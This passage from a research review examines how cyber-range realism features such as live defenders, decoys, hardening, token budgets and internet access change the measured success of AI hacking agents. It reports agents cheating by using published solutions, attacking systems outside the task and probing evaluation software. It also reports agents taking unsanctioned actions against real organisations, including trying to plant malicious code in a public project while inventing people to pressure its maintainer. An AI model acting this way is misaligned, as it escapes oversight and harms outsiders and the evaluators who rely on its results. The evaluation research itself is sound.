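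The table shows the average damage from the attack, in points that reflect how sensitive the compromised machines were and how long Lore controlled them. Lore either headed for one target or explored widely. Two of the defenders had learned their strategy by trial and error in a simulator.

| Defender | Targeted attack, no users | Targeted attack, users | Exploring attack, no users | Exploring attack, users |
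|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rules | 931 | 1,479 | 1,344 | 2,050 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 816 | 1,435 | 918 | 1,815 |
| Trained on faulty alerts | 1,673 | 1,655 | 3,816 | 3,032 |

Users increased the damage by 53% to 98% when the defender followed fixed rules or had trained on perfect alerts, but changed it by about 1% when there was no defender. Each combination had only about eight episodes, but chance would not easily produce any of the four increases (own calculations). The users roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, and the researchers suspect that Lore gained time while the defenders dealt with these alerts.

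The defender that had trained on faulty alerts acted less often, and background users didn't increase the damage it suffered. How much these users help the attacker therefore depends on how the defender treats alerts. Five people also tried the task and were the best at ignoring false alerts, but background users were present in all their episodes, so the results don't show how much those users hindered them.

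In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) studied a model of the same network. Their program works out which attack steps are possible at each moment but runs no real machines. They tested defenders with perfect alerts and with alerts that had a 1% error rate. At every time step, each attack step had a 1% chance of being reported falsely or, if it had happened, of being missed. They also examined the network version, the attacker's entry point and search rule, and the random seed, but only the error rate had a significant effect on the defenders' results.

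Those results combine the damage from the attack with the penalty for machines that the defender disabled. With perfect alerts, the defender with fixed rules cut the total from about 81,000 points to 6,000. With errors in the alerts, it cut the total only to about 62,000, losing roughly three quarters of its benefit (own calculation). Some of that loss came from disabling healthy machines, which doesn't help the attacker reach its goal.

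The finding that only alert errors mattered probably doesn't hold for real networks. The three attackers in that test followed simple search rules, and when Nyberg and colleagues tested an attacker that had learned from experience, every defender did significantly worse. On the emulated network, Lore's choice of strategy affected the results more than any other factor, including the users. The simulator also represents users only as a source of false alerts, which builds in the assumption that they matter only in that way.

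Both studies measure how well automated defenders cope with scripted attackers, so they are indirect evidence about AI attackers. They suggest that the cover user activity gives an attacker matters mainly when a defender is monitoring the network. But the finding that users make no difference on an undefended network may not apply to AI agents, because Lore doesn't read employees' emails. An AI agent might find a password in them or waste tokens reading them.

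No published experiment appears to have tested an AI agent on the same network with and without simulated users. This is the most important missing comparison, and it should include a defender, since that is where the users affected Lore's results.

### Harmless hosts as clutter

In some episodes on the 37-machine network, the researchers removed machines chosen at random from three that Lore didn't need. This had no significant effect on any defender's results. But the change was small, and Lore had a list of machines to ignore when it was heading for one target.

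Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tested AI agents on harmless hosts more directly. They collected 17 published web flaws and arranged them in four ways:

- **Alone.** The agent attacks one flaw on one host.
- **In groups.** In seven tasks, the agent faces several services at once and doesn't know how many are vulnerable.
- **In chains.** In five tasks, the agent can reach some hosts only through others.
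- **Behind a firewall.** In three tasks, a program filters the requests that reach a vulnerable website.

Seven models attempted each task five times, using the same scaffold. Three open-weight models scored little or nothing. The other four models' scores, given below, appear to be shares of all flags captured in each arrangement.

| Model | Alone | In groups | In chains | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
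| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% | Unclear | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

The published chain score for GPT-5-mini, 32%, is inconsistent with the model's overall score. All seven models are much weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy, so the zero scores behind firewalls are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

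Liu and colleagues conclude that harmless hosts severely impair the agents' ability to find targets. However, only two of the seven group tasks, holding 4 of the 19 flags, include any harmless services. Each of those two tasks has one copy of Gitea and one of WordPress, both common web applications. As an example, the researchers cite a flaw that several models exploited when it was presented alone but none exploited when it was in a group. According to their appendix, that group had no harmless services.

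The drop from single flaws to groups therefore mostly reflects facing several vulnerable services at once. The step budget may explain part of the drop, since agents had 80 steps for a single flaw but only 150 for a group, or 50 per flaw in a group of three (own calculation).

PACEbench includes a pair of tasks that have the same three flaws and differ only in the two harmless services that one of them adds. Running both tasks many times would measure the effect of those two services, but an intruder in a company's network would find far more harmless services than that.

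Harmless hosts may be cheap to check if they look harmless. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking a host for published flaws costs an attacker $0.002 to $0.003, so 1,000 harmless hosts would add $2 to $3. This is less than 2% of the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost (own calculation). A host that looks vulnerable but isn't would cost far more to check, because the agent has to try an attack to find out.

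### Full context or long search

Clutter can make an agent run out of time before it reaches the vulnerable host, or fill its context with output from harmless hosts. If surveying a host produces 3,000 tokens of output, a 32,000-token context fills after about ten hosts, while a million-token context has room for more than 300 (own calculations on an invented figure). When the context is full, the run may stop, or the scaffold may shorten the earlier text and lose an important detail. Even before that, the model may overlook one useful line among thousands.

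Liu and colleagues blame limited context for the failures of two open-weight models on groups and chains. DeepSeek-V3 has a context limit of 64,000 tokens and Qwen3-32B has one of 32,000. Both often exceeded their limits and stopped, although the scaffold summarised earlier steps. But these models were also weak on single flaws, solving 1 and 2 of the 17 respectively. At those rates, their chances of capturing none of the 19 flags in groups would be 32% and 9% (own calculations, treating the flags as independent). A larger context also didn't clearly help the stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's context limit is about eight times that of o4-mini, but they did equally well on single flaws, and each did slightly better on one of the two harder arrangements.

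Logs of failed runs would help separate the two causes. If the agent never examined the vulnerable host, the search was too long. If it saw the weakness but later ignored it, the context is a more likely cause, especially if the agent succeeds when restarted with a short summary of the same facts.

An experimenter can also add irrelevant text to each command's output without changing the hosts. The search then takes the same number of steps, so a drop in success would point to the longer context as the cause. To test the effect of the search alone, the experimenter could add harmless hosts and have a program remove their output from the agent's context. Such tests would have to cover several scaffolds, because the overloaded contexts that worried Singer and colleagues depend partly on how a scaffold handles output.

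### Decoys that agents can ignore

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fixed decoy, such as misleading files, on six models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than 4 of 20 steps. The researchers then built a system in which a language model invents more files and services as the intruder explores. This system absorbed about half of the agents' tool calls, and none of the four attacking models compromised any of 15 real web applications in three attempts each.

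In *AgentTrap* (2026), the decoy gives the agent a series of false responses that build on each other. Across eight publicly available agents, the success rate against one real flaw fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. Because the agents started near 100%, the 17-point drop may understate the effect. The same reduction in log-odds would lower a 50% success rate to about 14% (own calculation).

The agent's instructions can change how well decoys work. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a result for Rouxii, an attacking agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots (decoy systems that record what intruders do) when its prompt listed typical clues, and 19% when it didn't. Testing decoys against an unprepared agent may therefore greatly overestimate their effect on an attacker who expects them.

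Decoys can also waste the attacker's budget. Xie and colleagues mixed 8 honeypots with 12 vulnerable machines and gave an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini between $1 and $5 to spend. With $5, the agent broke into 3.7 real machines on average when it used evidence about honeypots to choose its targets, compared with 2.3 when it chose at random. But with $4, it spent only about 6% of its budget on honeypots under either strategy (own calculation). Every run included honeypots, so the experiment doesn't show how many more machines the agent would have broken into without them.

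### Decoys combined with other defences

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Before each attack, a language model read the web application's source code, planted decoys and predicted which pages an intruder would attack. A router then screened for suspicious requests. Once it identified an attacker, it sent all of that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

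The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Each made one scored run per task.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, defence | Copy compromised, defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks from CVE-Bench | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
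| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's defended CVE-Bench tasks had no valid run, but that is not enough to explain the drop. ARTEX still found working attacks in many runs, but used them on the copy. The defence therefore protected the real application mainly by redirecting the attacks.

It is unclear how much the decoys contributed. In 28 of ARTEX's 51 valid defended runs, the router identified the attacker from its attack on a page the defender had predicted to be risky. Decoys and fake pages exposed the attacker in the other 23 (own calculations). Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that simply blocked identified attackers, which might have protected the real target just as well.

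The decoys did mislead ARTEX, which reported a planted secret as genuine in a quarter of the defended tasks, including those with an extended version of the defence. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 defended runs. A range whose scoring program accepted any plausible secret would have counted ARTEX's failures as successes.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of decoys from that of hardening, using a small model and one mock web service that leaked a key to its records. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak, in none of 20 after Ghifiardi closed it, and in none of 20 when he put a fake key in its place. Using the fake key got the agent cut off in 19 of those last 20 sessions. He concludes that hardening prevented the thefts and that decoys added detection.

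The first part of that conclusion is only partly justified. Closing the leak had already lowered the success rate to zero, so decoys couldn't lower it further. Measuring how well decoys alone prevent intrusion would require sessions with decoys present and the leak still open. Ghifiardi ran two such sessions with a different small model, and in both the agent ignored the decoys and took the records in six requests. This suggests that decoys placed beside an easy route do little to prevent intrusion, but two sessions can't rule out a moderate effect.

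Decoys help detect intruders because legitimate users should have no reason to touch them. But in one of Ghifiardi's exploratory runs, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key used the fake one and lost its access. If a company's ordinary users include AI agents, their mistakes could trigger enough false alarms to hide a real intrusion.

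## Effects of the model, its tools, its budget and faults in the range

How well decoys worked depended partly on the attacking agent's prompt, which isn't a feature of the network. Other factors outside the network can change a score as much as any realism dimension. Replacing a simple scaffold with Incalmo, while keeping the same model, raised the number of MHBench networks beaten from 3 to 37 of 40, or 85 percentage points (own calculation). By comparison, putting AI defenders on every host lowered the share of flags captured by 67 and 100 percentage points on two MHBench networks. The two measures differ, but the scaffold's effect is clearly among the largest found.

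### What Incalmo does for the model

Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo after studying how simpler agents failed on ten of their networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of ExpertPromptShell's commands were irrelevant to a successful attack, such as trying to exploit services that had no flaw. When the agent attempted something relevant, it used the wrong commands 6% to 41% of the time. It also controlled the hosts it took over poorly, often repeating the original break-in to run each new command.

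In Incalmo, the model only plans the attack, and conventional software carries it out. The model writes short programs that call on five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, search a host for information, and copy data out. To move to another host, for instance, the software checks which known flaws the target has, looks for a matching attack in a library and runs it.

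Three services support this work. The first keeps a structured record of every host the agent has found, the second uses that record to find possible routes to a target, and the third maintains reliable connections to captured hosts. The model can query the record and the routes as needed, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its context.

Singer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo to see what each contributed.

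| Version of Incalmo | What changed | Networks beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| No high-level tasks | The model chose from 19 small predefined actions | 0 of 10 with all ten models |
| No information services | The model could not query the record or the routes | 1 to 5 fewer than the complete version |
| Model carries out all tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the software for all five tasks | 0 of 3 |
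| Model carries out one task | Sonnet 3.5 replaced the software for lateral movement only | 3 of 3 |

The 19 small actions were much the same as those Incalmo's own software uses. The models therefore had the actions they needed to attack, but couldn't combine them into a working sequence. Much of the complete version's skill is in the scaffold, so a high score with Incalmo is weaker evidence of the model's ability than the same score with a plain command line would be.

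The benefit of the information services is less certain. The conventional software could still use them in the reduced version, so the experiment tests only whether the model benefits from direct access. In the example the researchers report, GPT-4o mini beat three networks without the services, while GPT-4o beat eight with them. Unless the different model names are an error, some of that difference comes from using a larger model.

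Because Incalmo relies on an attack library, it might go from success to failure if a designer replaced a planted flaw with an equally easy one that the library doesn't cover. An agent that writes its own attacks might do just as well as before. Incalmo's failure would reflect the library's coverage rather than the difficulty of the flaw.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably need less help. Singer and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 in CAI, an open-source scaffold in which the model issues its own commands, and it captured no critical asset on any of the ten networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 in a later version of CAI, and it captured flags in at least six of eight MHBench scenarios, including every flag in four of them. Some of the eight scenarios were smaller and the scoring was different, but Opus 4.6 can evidently link the steps of an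 attack without Incalmo's high-level tasks.

### Why a weak agent can't show the effect of layout

ExpertPromptShell beat only three of the 40 MHBench networks, which is too few to show whether it does worse on large ones. Even if all three were among the 20 smallest, this would be poor evidence, because three successes would all fall in the same half, whether the smaller or the larger, by chance 23% of the time. Incalmo failed on only three networks, so the same problem applies to its failures.

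An agent that succeeded on 20 of the 40 networks would be much more useful for detecting an effect of network size. If it succeeded on 14 of the small networks and 6 of the large ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time (own calculations).

More runs would reduce statistical uncertainty, but the measured effect of layout would still depend on the agent's ability. An agent that spends most of its commands on irrelevant work and rarely gets past the first host will seldom reach the point where a second subnet or a longer path could stop it. Layout therefore has almost no effect on that agent's success, though the same layout could seriously hinder a better agent.

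A deliberately weakened scaffold may therefore be better for measuring the effects of network changes than a very good or very bad one. Incalmo without its information services succeeded on some networks and failed on others, so a change in layout could raise or lower its score. The result would apply to the weakened agent, though, and researchers would have to check whether stronger agents respond in the same way.

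### The same range with different models

The Last Ones is the best available example of how much the choice of model matters, because AISI has tested many models on it. The range has about 20 hosts in 4 subnets, and the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
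|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) presents the two Mythos results as a sign that a model can improve noticeably without a new release. The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons (own calculation). But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

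Both checkpoints are called "Claude Mythos Preview", which could lead a researcher to miss the effect of a defence. Suppose a defence halves the newer checkpoint's success rate from 60% to 30%, and the earlier checkpoint succeeds 30% of the time without defenders. A researcher who tested the earlier checkpoint on an undefended range and the newer one on a defended range would find a 30% success rate in both, and could conclude that the defence did nothing.

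The choice of model also determines which realism features can affect measured success. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 is at the floor and GPT-5.6 Sol is near the ceiling. The Mythos checkpoints fall in between, so they would have been good test subjects. New models appear so often that a range may be useful for testing realism features for only a few months.

A short path can also hide differences between models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On a range with only 11 steps, the two would have looked about equally capable. Lengthening the path from 11 to 32 steps would then seem to affect GLM-5.2 more than Opus 4.6, at least in the number of steps completed.

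### Tokens, hours and money

AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, performance kept rising up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI thinks it would probably have risen further with more tokens. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), AISI's chart of the results shows that older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones improve steeply after the first million tokens. A limit below a million would have hidden most of the difference between older and newer models.

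A low token limit can also make a task look harder than it is. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest short-suite tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time. The agent had the skill to solve that task but needed more tokens, so its earlier failures were not due to the task's type of weakness.

The measured effect of a realism feature depends on the kind of budget a run has, as well as its size. Login rate limits can delay an agent for hours but use hardly any tokens, so a run with only a token budget will understate their effect. A run with only a time budget will understate the effect of clutter, because going through a server full of irrelevant files uses tokens but very little time.

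Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in dollar cost. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time (own calculations on an invented success rate). DeepSeek V4-Pro did so poorly on The Last Ones that its real chance there may be much lower.

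A bigger budget helps only if the scaffold can use it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw that in sessions longer than eight hours, CAI summarised earlier text to make room in the model's context. The summaries left out passwords and scan results, so the agent rescanned hosts and repeated attacks it had already finished. The researchers reduced the problem by having the agent save its findings to a file for each host. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that long runs on The Last Ones also rely on shortening earlier text, so part of the benefit of a larger budget there may depend on how well the scaffold does this.

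### Flags by model on the Dante lab

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three models and three ways of organising the attack on Dante, the 15-machine commercial lab. An agent could work alone, start other agents that worked separately, or lead a team whose members exchanged messages. The table shows the best run for each combination they report.

| Model | Organisation | Flags, out of 27 | Length |
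|---|---|---|---|
| alias2-mini | Team | 1 | 7 h 45 min |
| Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 8 | 8 h 24 min |
| Opus 4.5 | Separate agents | 6 | 8 h 27 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Separate agents | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Team | 19, of which 14 counted | 8 h 16 min |

The researchers conclude that the model matters most. Singer and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their own experiments, where Incalmo's design mattered more than model size. Incalmo worked on most of the ten networks even with small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5.

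These conclusions are compatible because each group varied one factor much more than the other. All three ways of organising the attack on Dante used the same tools and left the model to issue the commands. With Incalmo, the model no longer had to issue the commands, which was the part weaker models did worst. Neither result supports a general ranking of models and scaffolds.

### Faults that look like difficulty

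The 8 flags for Opus 4.5 come from the best of ten runs. Eight of those runs ended with at most one flag because the connection to the lab dropped or a tool stopped responding. A researcher who counted the broken runs as failures would therefore get an average between 0.8 and 2.4 flags (own calculation), less than a third of the best score. Some of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may also be due to luck with the connection, but Opus 4.6 got 14 valid flags under all three arrangements, which suggests that most of the gap is real.

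Broken connections particularly distort comparisons between small and large networks. Suppose a connection has a 10% chance of failing in any hour, and an agent always succeeds if nothing breaks. It would succeed in 90% of runs on a network that takes one hour, but in only 43% of runs on a network that takes eight (own calculations on invented numbers). The larger network would appear harder, with a success rate 47 percentage points lower, although its design affected the agent only by making runs longer.

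Excluding the broken runs solves this only if the faults are unrelated to what the agent does. For example, heavy scanning might overload a connection, and the excluded runs would then mostly be those in which the agent scanned heavily. Long runs are also more likely to break than short ones, so the completed runs would include too many quick successes.

A fault in the range can produce the same score as a defence. This happened in one undefended session on the enterprise network, when workstations crashed. Other faults help the attacker, as the router fault in Zero Energy probably did.

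### Shortcuts around the network

The team of Opus 4.6 agents that captured 19 flags on Dante had found published solutions to the lab on the internet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted only 14 of the flags as captured through real attacks. Without that check, the team would have seemed 36% better than a single agent (own calculation), although it was no better. The researchers then added rules against cheating to the prompt, which reduced the cheating.

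Published solutions are a problem mainly in older or commercial ranges. If researchers compared Dante with a new private range and gave agents internet access in both, the private range would look harder partly because no solutions to it had been published.

Besides looking up answers, agents have taken other shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes agents that attacked systems outside the task, including the one they were running on, and probed the evaluation software for the solution. An automated monitor found attempts to cheat by every model it examined. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). AISI warns that the monitor may have missed some attempts.

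An attempt to cheat doesn't necessarily raise the score. AISI reviews the logs of its published evaluations by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. When AISI asked the models about cheating, they didn't reliably admit to it and said it was wrong less than half the time, so their accounts are a poor substitute for this review.

Shortcuts can also hide the effect of a realism feature, because an agent has more reason to look for one when the intended route is hard. Suppose hardening lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 20% when no shortcuts are available. If shortcuts turn 5% of failed runs into successes on the easy network and 25% on the hardened one, the measured rates are 62% and 40%. Hardening then appears to lower success by 22 percentage points instead of 40 (own calculations on invented numbers). AISI's *Incident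 Report* (2026) gives some support to the idea that difficulty encourages shortcuts, though it also found that agents sometimes broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### What earlier runs leave behind

Researchers usually treat runs as independent, which requires each one to start from the same state. This condition failed in Sperisen and colleagues' capture-the-flag tests, when one AI model used the progress a different model had left on the target. This saved the later model time and money, and its result partly reflected the earlier model's work.

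Leftovers from earlier attacks make results depend on the order of the runs. If an experimenter runs ten attacks without a defender and then ten with one, without clearing the tools and open accounts that earlier attacks left on the machines, the later attackers get a head start and the defender looks less effective than it is. Leftovers on the defender's side can have the opposite effect, as the accumulated alerts did in the Microsoft Defender lab.

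Resetting a range's virtual machines may not remove everything an agent leaves behind. During AISI's July 2026 tests, an agent posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to use accounts and files it had created. Other agents working on the same challenge found and used them. None of this was stored on the range, so a reset would not have removed it.

The platform that hosts a range can also reveal information to the agent. AISI's *Blog* summarises an April 2026 experiment in which an agent inside one of the institute's sandboxes (isolated test environments) identified AISI by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that knows who is testing it and what they have tested before starts from a different position than the designers intended.

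A network with traces of an earlier intrusion can be more realistic than a clean one. Sperisen and colleagues point out that companies may only partly repair the damage from an intrusion, so AI agents could build on what remains. The two military and enterprise scenarios that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used deliberately contain malware and other traces of a fictional earlier attack. Such traces are a legitimate realism feature if the designers choose them and restore the same ones before every run. Traces that accumulate by accident change the network from one run to the next, so it is unclear which network the average score describes.

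### Internet access as a realism dimension

AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests because real attackers have it and AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools. It judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. In July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times on two ranges with internet access and with the developers' cyber misuse filters switched off.

In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (own calculation, by subtraction). The nine runs are not independent observations, because some agents continued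 work that others had started.

The tests were meant to compare an existing range with a new one, as a sensitivity study must. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. If this error was more common on one range than on the other, it would have created a difference in success rates that was not caused by the networks.

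Internet access may also have affected the contrast between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Agents on The Last Ones probably had it, since AISI says it was standard in its cyber testing at the time of the July incident, but agents on Zero Energy, the newer range, did not. The lack of access is another possible reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, alongside the hardening and the missing planted path.

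AISI has since stopped treating internet access as the default, and testers now have to justify it. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

An experimenter has more choices than on and off.

| Access | What it gives the agent | Problem for measurement |
|---|---|---|
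| None | Only its training and the tools supplied | Withholds public information that any attacker could find |
| Local copies of tools and flaw descriptions | The same material in every run | The copies may lack something a real attacker would use |
| Approved websites | Current tools and information | Sites may contain solutions or let agents leave messages |
| Open internet | Everything a real attacker can reach | Results can change from day to day, and agents can harm outsiders |

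Local copies are probably the best default for comparing networks, because they give agents most of what they legitimately need and don't change between runs. A list of approved websites can still be unsafe, since it would likely include GitHub, where agents left messages for each other.

A test network's actual configuration may differ from the intended one. OpenAI reports that Irregular meant to isolate some of its capture-the-flag tests from the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) confirms that models used such unintended access to take offensive actions in the real world. Experimenters therefore need to test the isolation themselves and log outgoing traffic during every run. Otherwise, they may attribute a success to the test network when it depended on internet access.

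### What a sensitivity figure applies to

On the 6-host MHBench network, live defence covering every host lowered Opus 4.6's measured success by 100 points. It would have had no measured effect against alias2-mini, which captured no flags even without a defender. The network and the defence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the attacking model, and neither figure measures sensitivity to live defence in general.

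Researchers who report how a realism feature affects an agent's success have to state which checkpoint and scaffold they used, how much time and how many tokens they allowed, what the agent could reach on the internet, what state the range was in at the start of each run, and how they counted runs that broke. Two studies that differ on any of these points can find different effects for the same feature even if neither made a mistake.

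Keeping the model constant is difficult when its developer can update or withdraw it. AISI notes that open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. GLM-5.2 could serve as a reference attacker for some years, even after stronger models can complete The Last Ones easily. It gets about a third of the way through that range, so the number of steps it completes could still rise or fall when a designer changes the network.

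## Experiments that would isolate each dimension

An experimenter can measure the effect of a realism dimension by building two versions of a network that differ only in that dimension and running the same agent against both. Copying a finished range and changing one feature is easy, but isolating that feature is hard because most changes to a network cause other changes.

### Matched versions of one network

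The goal, the starting access, the budget and the length of the attack path have to be the same in both versions. The budget has to include everything the agent spends. Xie and colleagues charged every model call to one budget, including the calls their agent made to check for honeypots, so extra checking left less money for attacks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses attack trees that record what each step requires and which steps depend on it. Comparing the trees of two versions shows whether a change has made the attack path longer or shorter by adding or removing a step.

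| Dimension | Change | What else must stay fixed | Check that the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and layout | Divide the same hosts among several segments | Hosts, weaknesses and passwords | Test which hosts can reach each other |
| Type of weakness | Replace a published flaw on the path with a newly written one | The access that the flaw gives | Confirm that the old attack fails, and log which flaw the agent uses |
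| Hardening | Apply strict settings or endpoint protection | One working path | Try an attack that the settings should block |
| Live defence | Let a defender respond to alerts | Hardening and monitoring tools | Stage a harmless intrusion and see whether the defender can isolate it |
| Background activity | Switch on simulated users | The users' accounts and files | Count logins, emails and false alerts |

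Layout is the easiest dimension to get wrong. In a flat network, the agent may be able to attack the last host directly, so dividing the network would lengthen the path as well as hide some hosts. Designers can keep the number of steps the same in both versions by protecting each host on the path with a password stored only on the previous host. Testing the number of hosts requires a separate pair of networks, one of which has extra hosts without weaknesses.

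Keeping the path length fixed can also remove part of the effect that the experimenter wants to measure, because hardening works partly by forcing intruders to take detours. Experimenters can reasonably either keep the paths equal, to measure how much harder each step becomes, or use a pair in which hardening may lengthen the path, to measure its total effect.

### Proof that every version works

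A security setting can look right in the configuration and have no effect. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose security fixes for an emulated company network and apply them as real device commands. The system then repeats a scripted attack to see whether fewer of its steps succeed. Of 139 fixes meant to filter traffic on network devices, only 5.8% disrupted the attack and kept the network usable. Many of the failed rules were placed where the attacker's traffic didn't pass, or came after another rule that had already let it through. An experimenter who didn't check whether the rules affected the attacker's traffic would wrongly conclude that filtering is useless.

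Every version also needs a reference solution, meaning a script or an expert's run that follows the intended path to the goal. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) ran the known solution against every variant of a set of hacking puzzles. They had to drop several puzzles, in some cases because the supplied solution contained a bug or wasn't a program they could run. Reference solutions therefore need testing within the agent's time limit.

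No script is guaranteed to succeed against a live defender. The experimenter can run the reference solution with the defender connected but told not to respond, which proves that the attack path exists at the start. If a skilled human then succeeds at least once against the active defender, the defended version is also solvable.

Real hardening sometimes closes every route. Experiments that use pairs of networks with a guaranteed route can't measure how often this happens, only how much harder the remaining route is to find and use. Measuring it requires networks without a planted path, such as Zero Energy. But if every agent fails on such a network, researchers can't tell whether a better agent could have succeeded.

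Legitimate services have to keep working too. Frydman and colleagues rejected any fix that stopped a machine from reaching another internal machine or loading a page from the internet. About 12% of the complete system's fixes failed this test, and some of them would otherwise have counted as successful defences. A network with a broken email server could still pass. A better check would perform ordinary employee tasks, such as logging in and opening a shared file, and would repeat them throughout the run if a defender can change settings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had no such rules, so they compared sessions of unequal length and credited defenders who had cut off every server.

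### Single and cumulative tests in COHORT

Frydman and colleagues first tested each fix by itself on a network that the system had reset to its original state. If the fix passed, the system added it to a second copy of the network, alongside the fixes already there. The system removed the new fix if it broke connectivity on that copy or let more attack steps succeed.

In the single tests, 46.7% of the complete system's 583 fixes passed. In the cumulative tests, the fixes together lowered the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, but the reduction stopped growing after the fourth fix. Later fixes that had worked alone therefore seem to have added little to the earlier ones. However, each series of tests produced only about 4.6 passing fixes on average (own calculation), so the reduction may also have stopped growing because few passing fixes were left to add.

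A single test shows whether a fix works on an unprotected network, while a cumulative test shows whether it improves on the fixes already there. Both miss fixes that work only in combination, because a fix had to pass alone before it could join the others. The cumulative result also depends on the order in which the models proposed the fixes. Frydman and colleagues acknowledge that the system never reconsidered an earlier choice.

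### Why a replayed attack can't replace an agent

COHORT's attacker is Caldera, a program that carries out a fixed list of steps. Its results don't vary between runs on an unchanged network, so any difference after a fix must come from that fix. An experimenter using an AI agent needs many runs to be that sure.

However, a scripted attacker doesn't look for another way in. In the earlier example of a host that could be entered through a software flaw or a stored password, patching the flaw lowered an agent's success from 84% to 60%. A replay of a successful attack through the flaw would always succeed before the patch and always fail after it, while a replay of one that used the password would succeed both times (own calculations). Replay can therefore greatly overestimate a defence's effect or miss it completely.

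The most successful fixes in COHORT may hinder a capable agent the least. Fixes that stopped a user account from running particular programs passed 82.1% of the time. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so they might have written replacements for the blocked programs.

The scripted attacker also starts with a working password for another host and knows where the sensitive files are, so it doesn't have to search the network for them. This may be why Frydman and colleagues found no significant difference between network sizes, with 48.9% of fixes passing on the small network, 48.5% on the medium one and 42.6% on the large one.

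Replay is much better for checking a range than for measuring an agent's success. Before the first run, an experimenter can replay one attack that the change should stop and another that should still work.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies several features in planned combinations. The smallest one has two features, each either off or on, and therefore four versions of the network. In this invented example, the features are a live defender and simulated users:

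| | No defender | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| **No users** | 60% | 30% |
| **Users** | 55% | 45% |

If an experimenter starts from the plain network and changes one thing at a time, the users lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and the defender lowers it by 30. Adding these effects predicts a success rate of 25% with both present, but the true rate is 45%.

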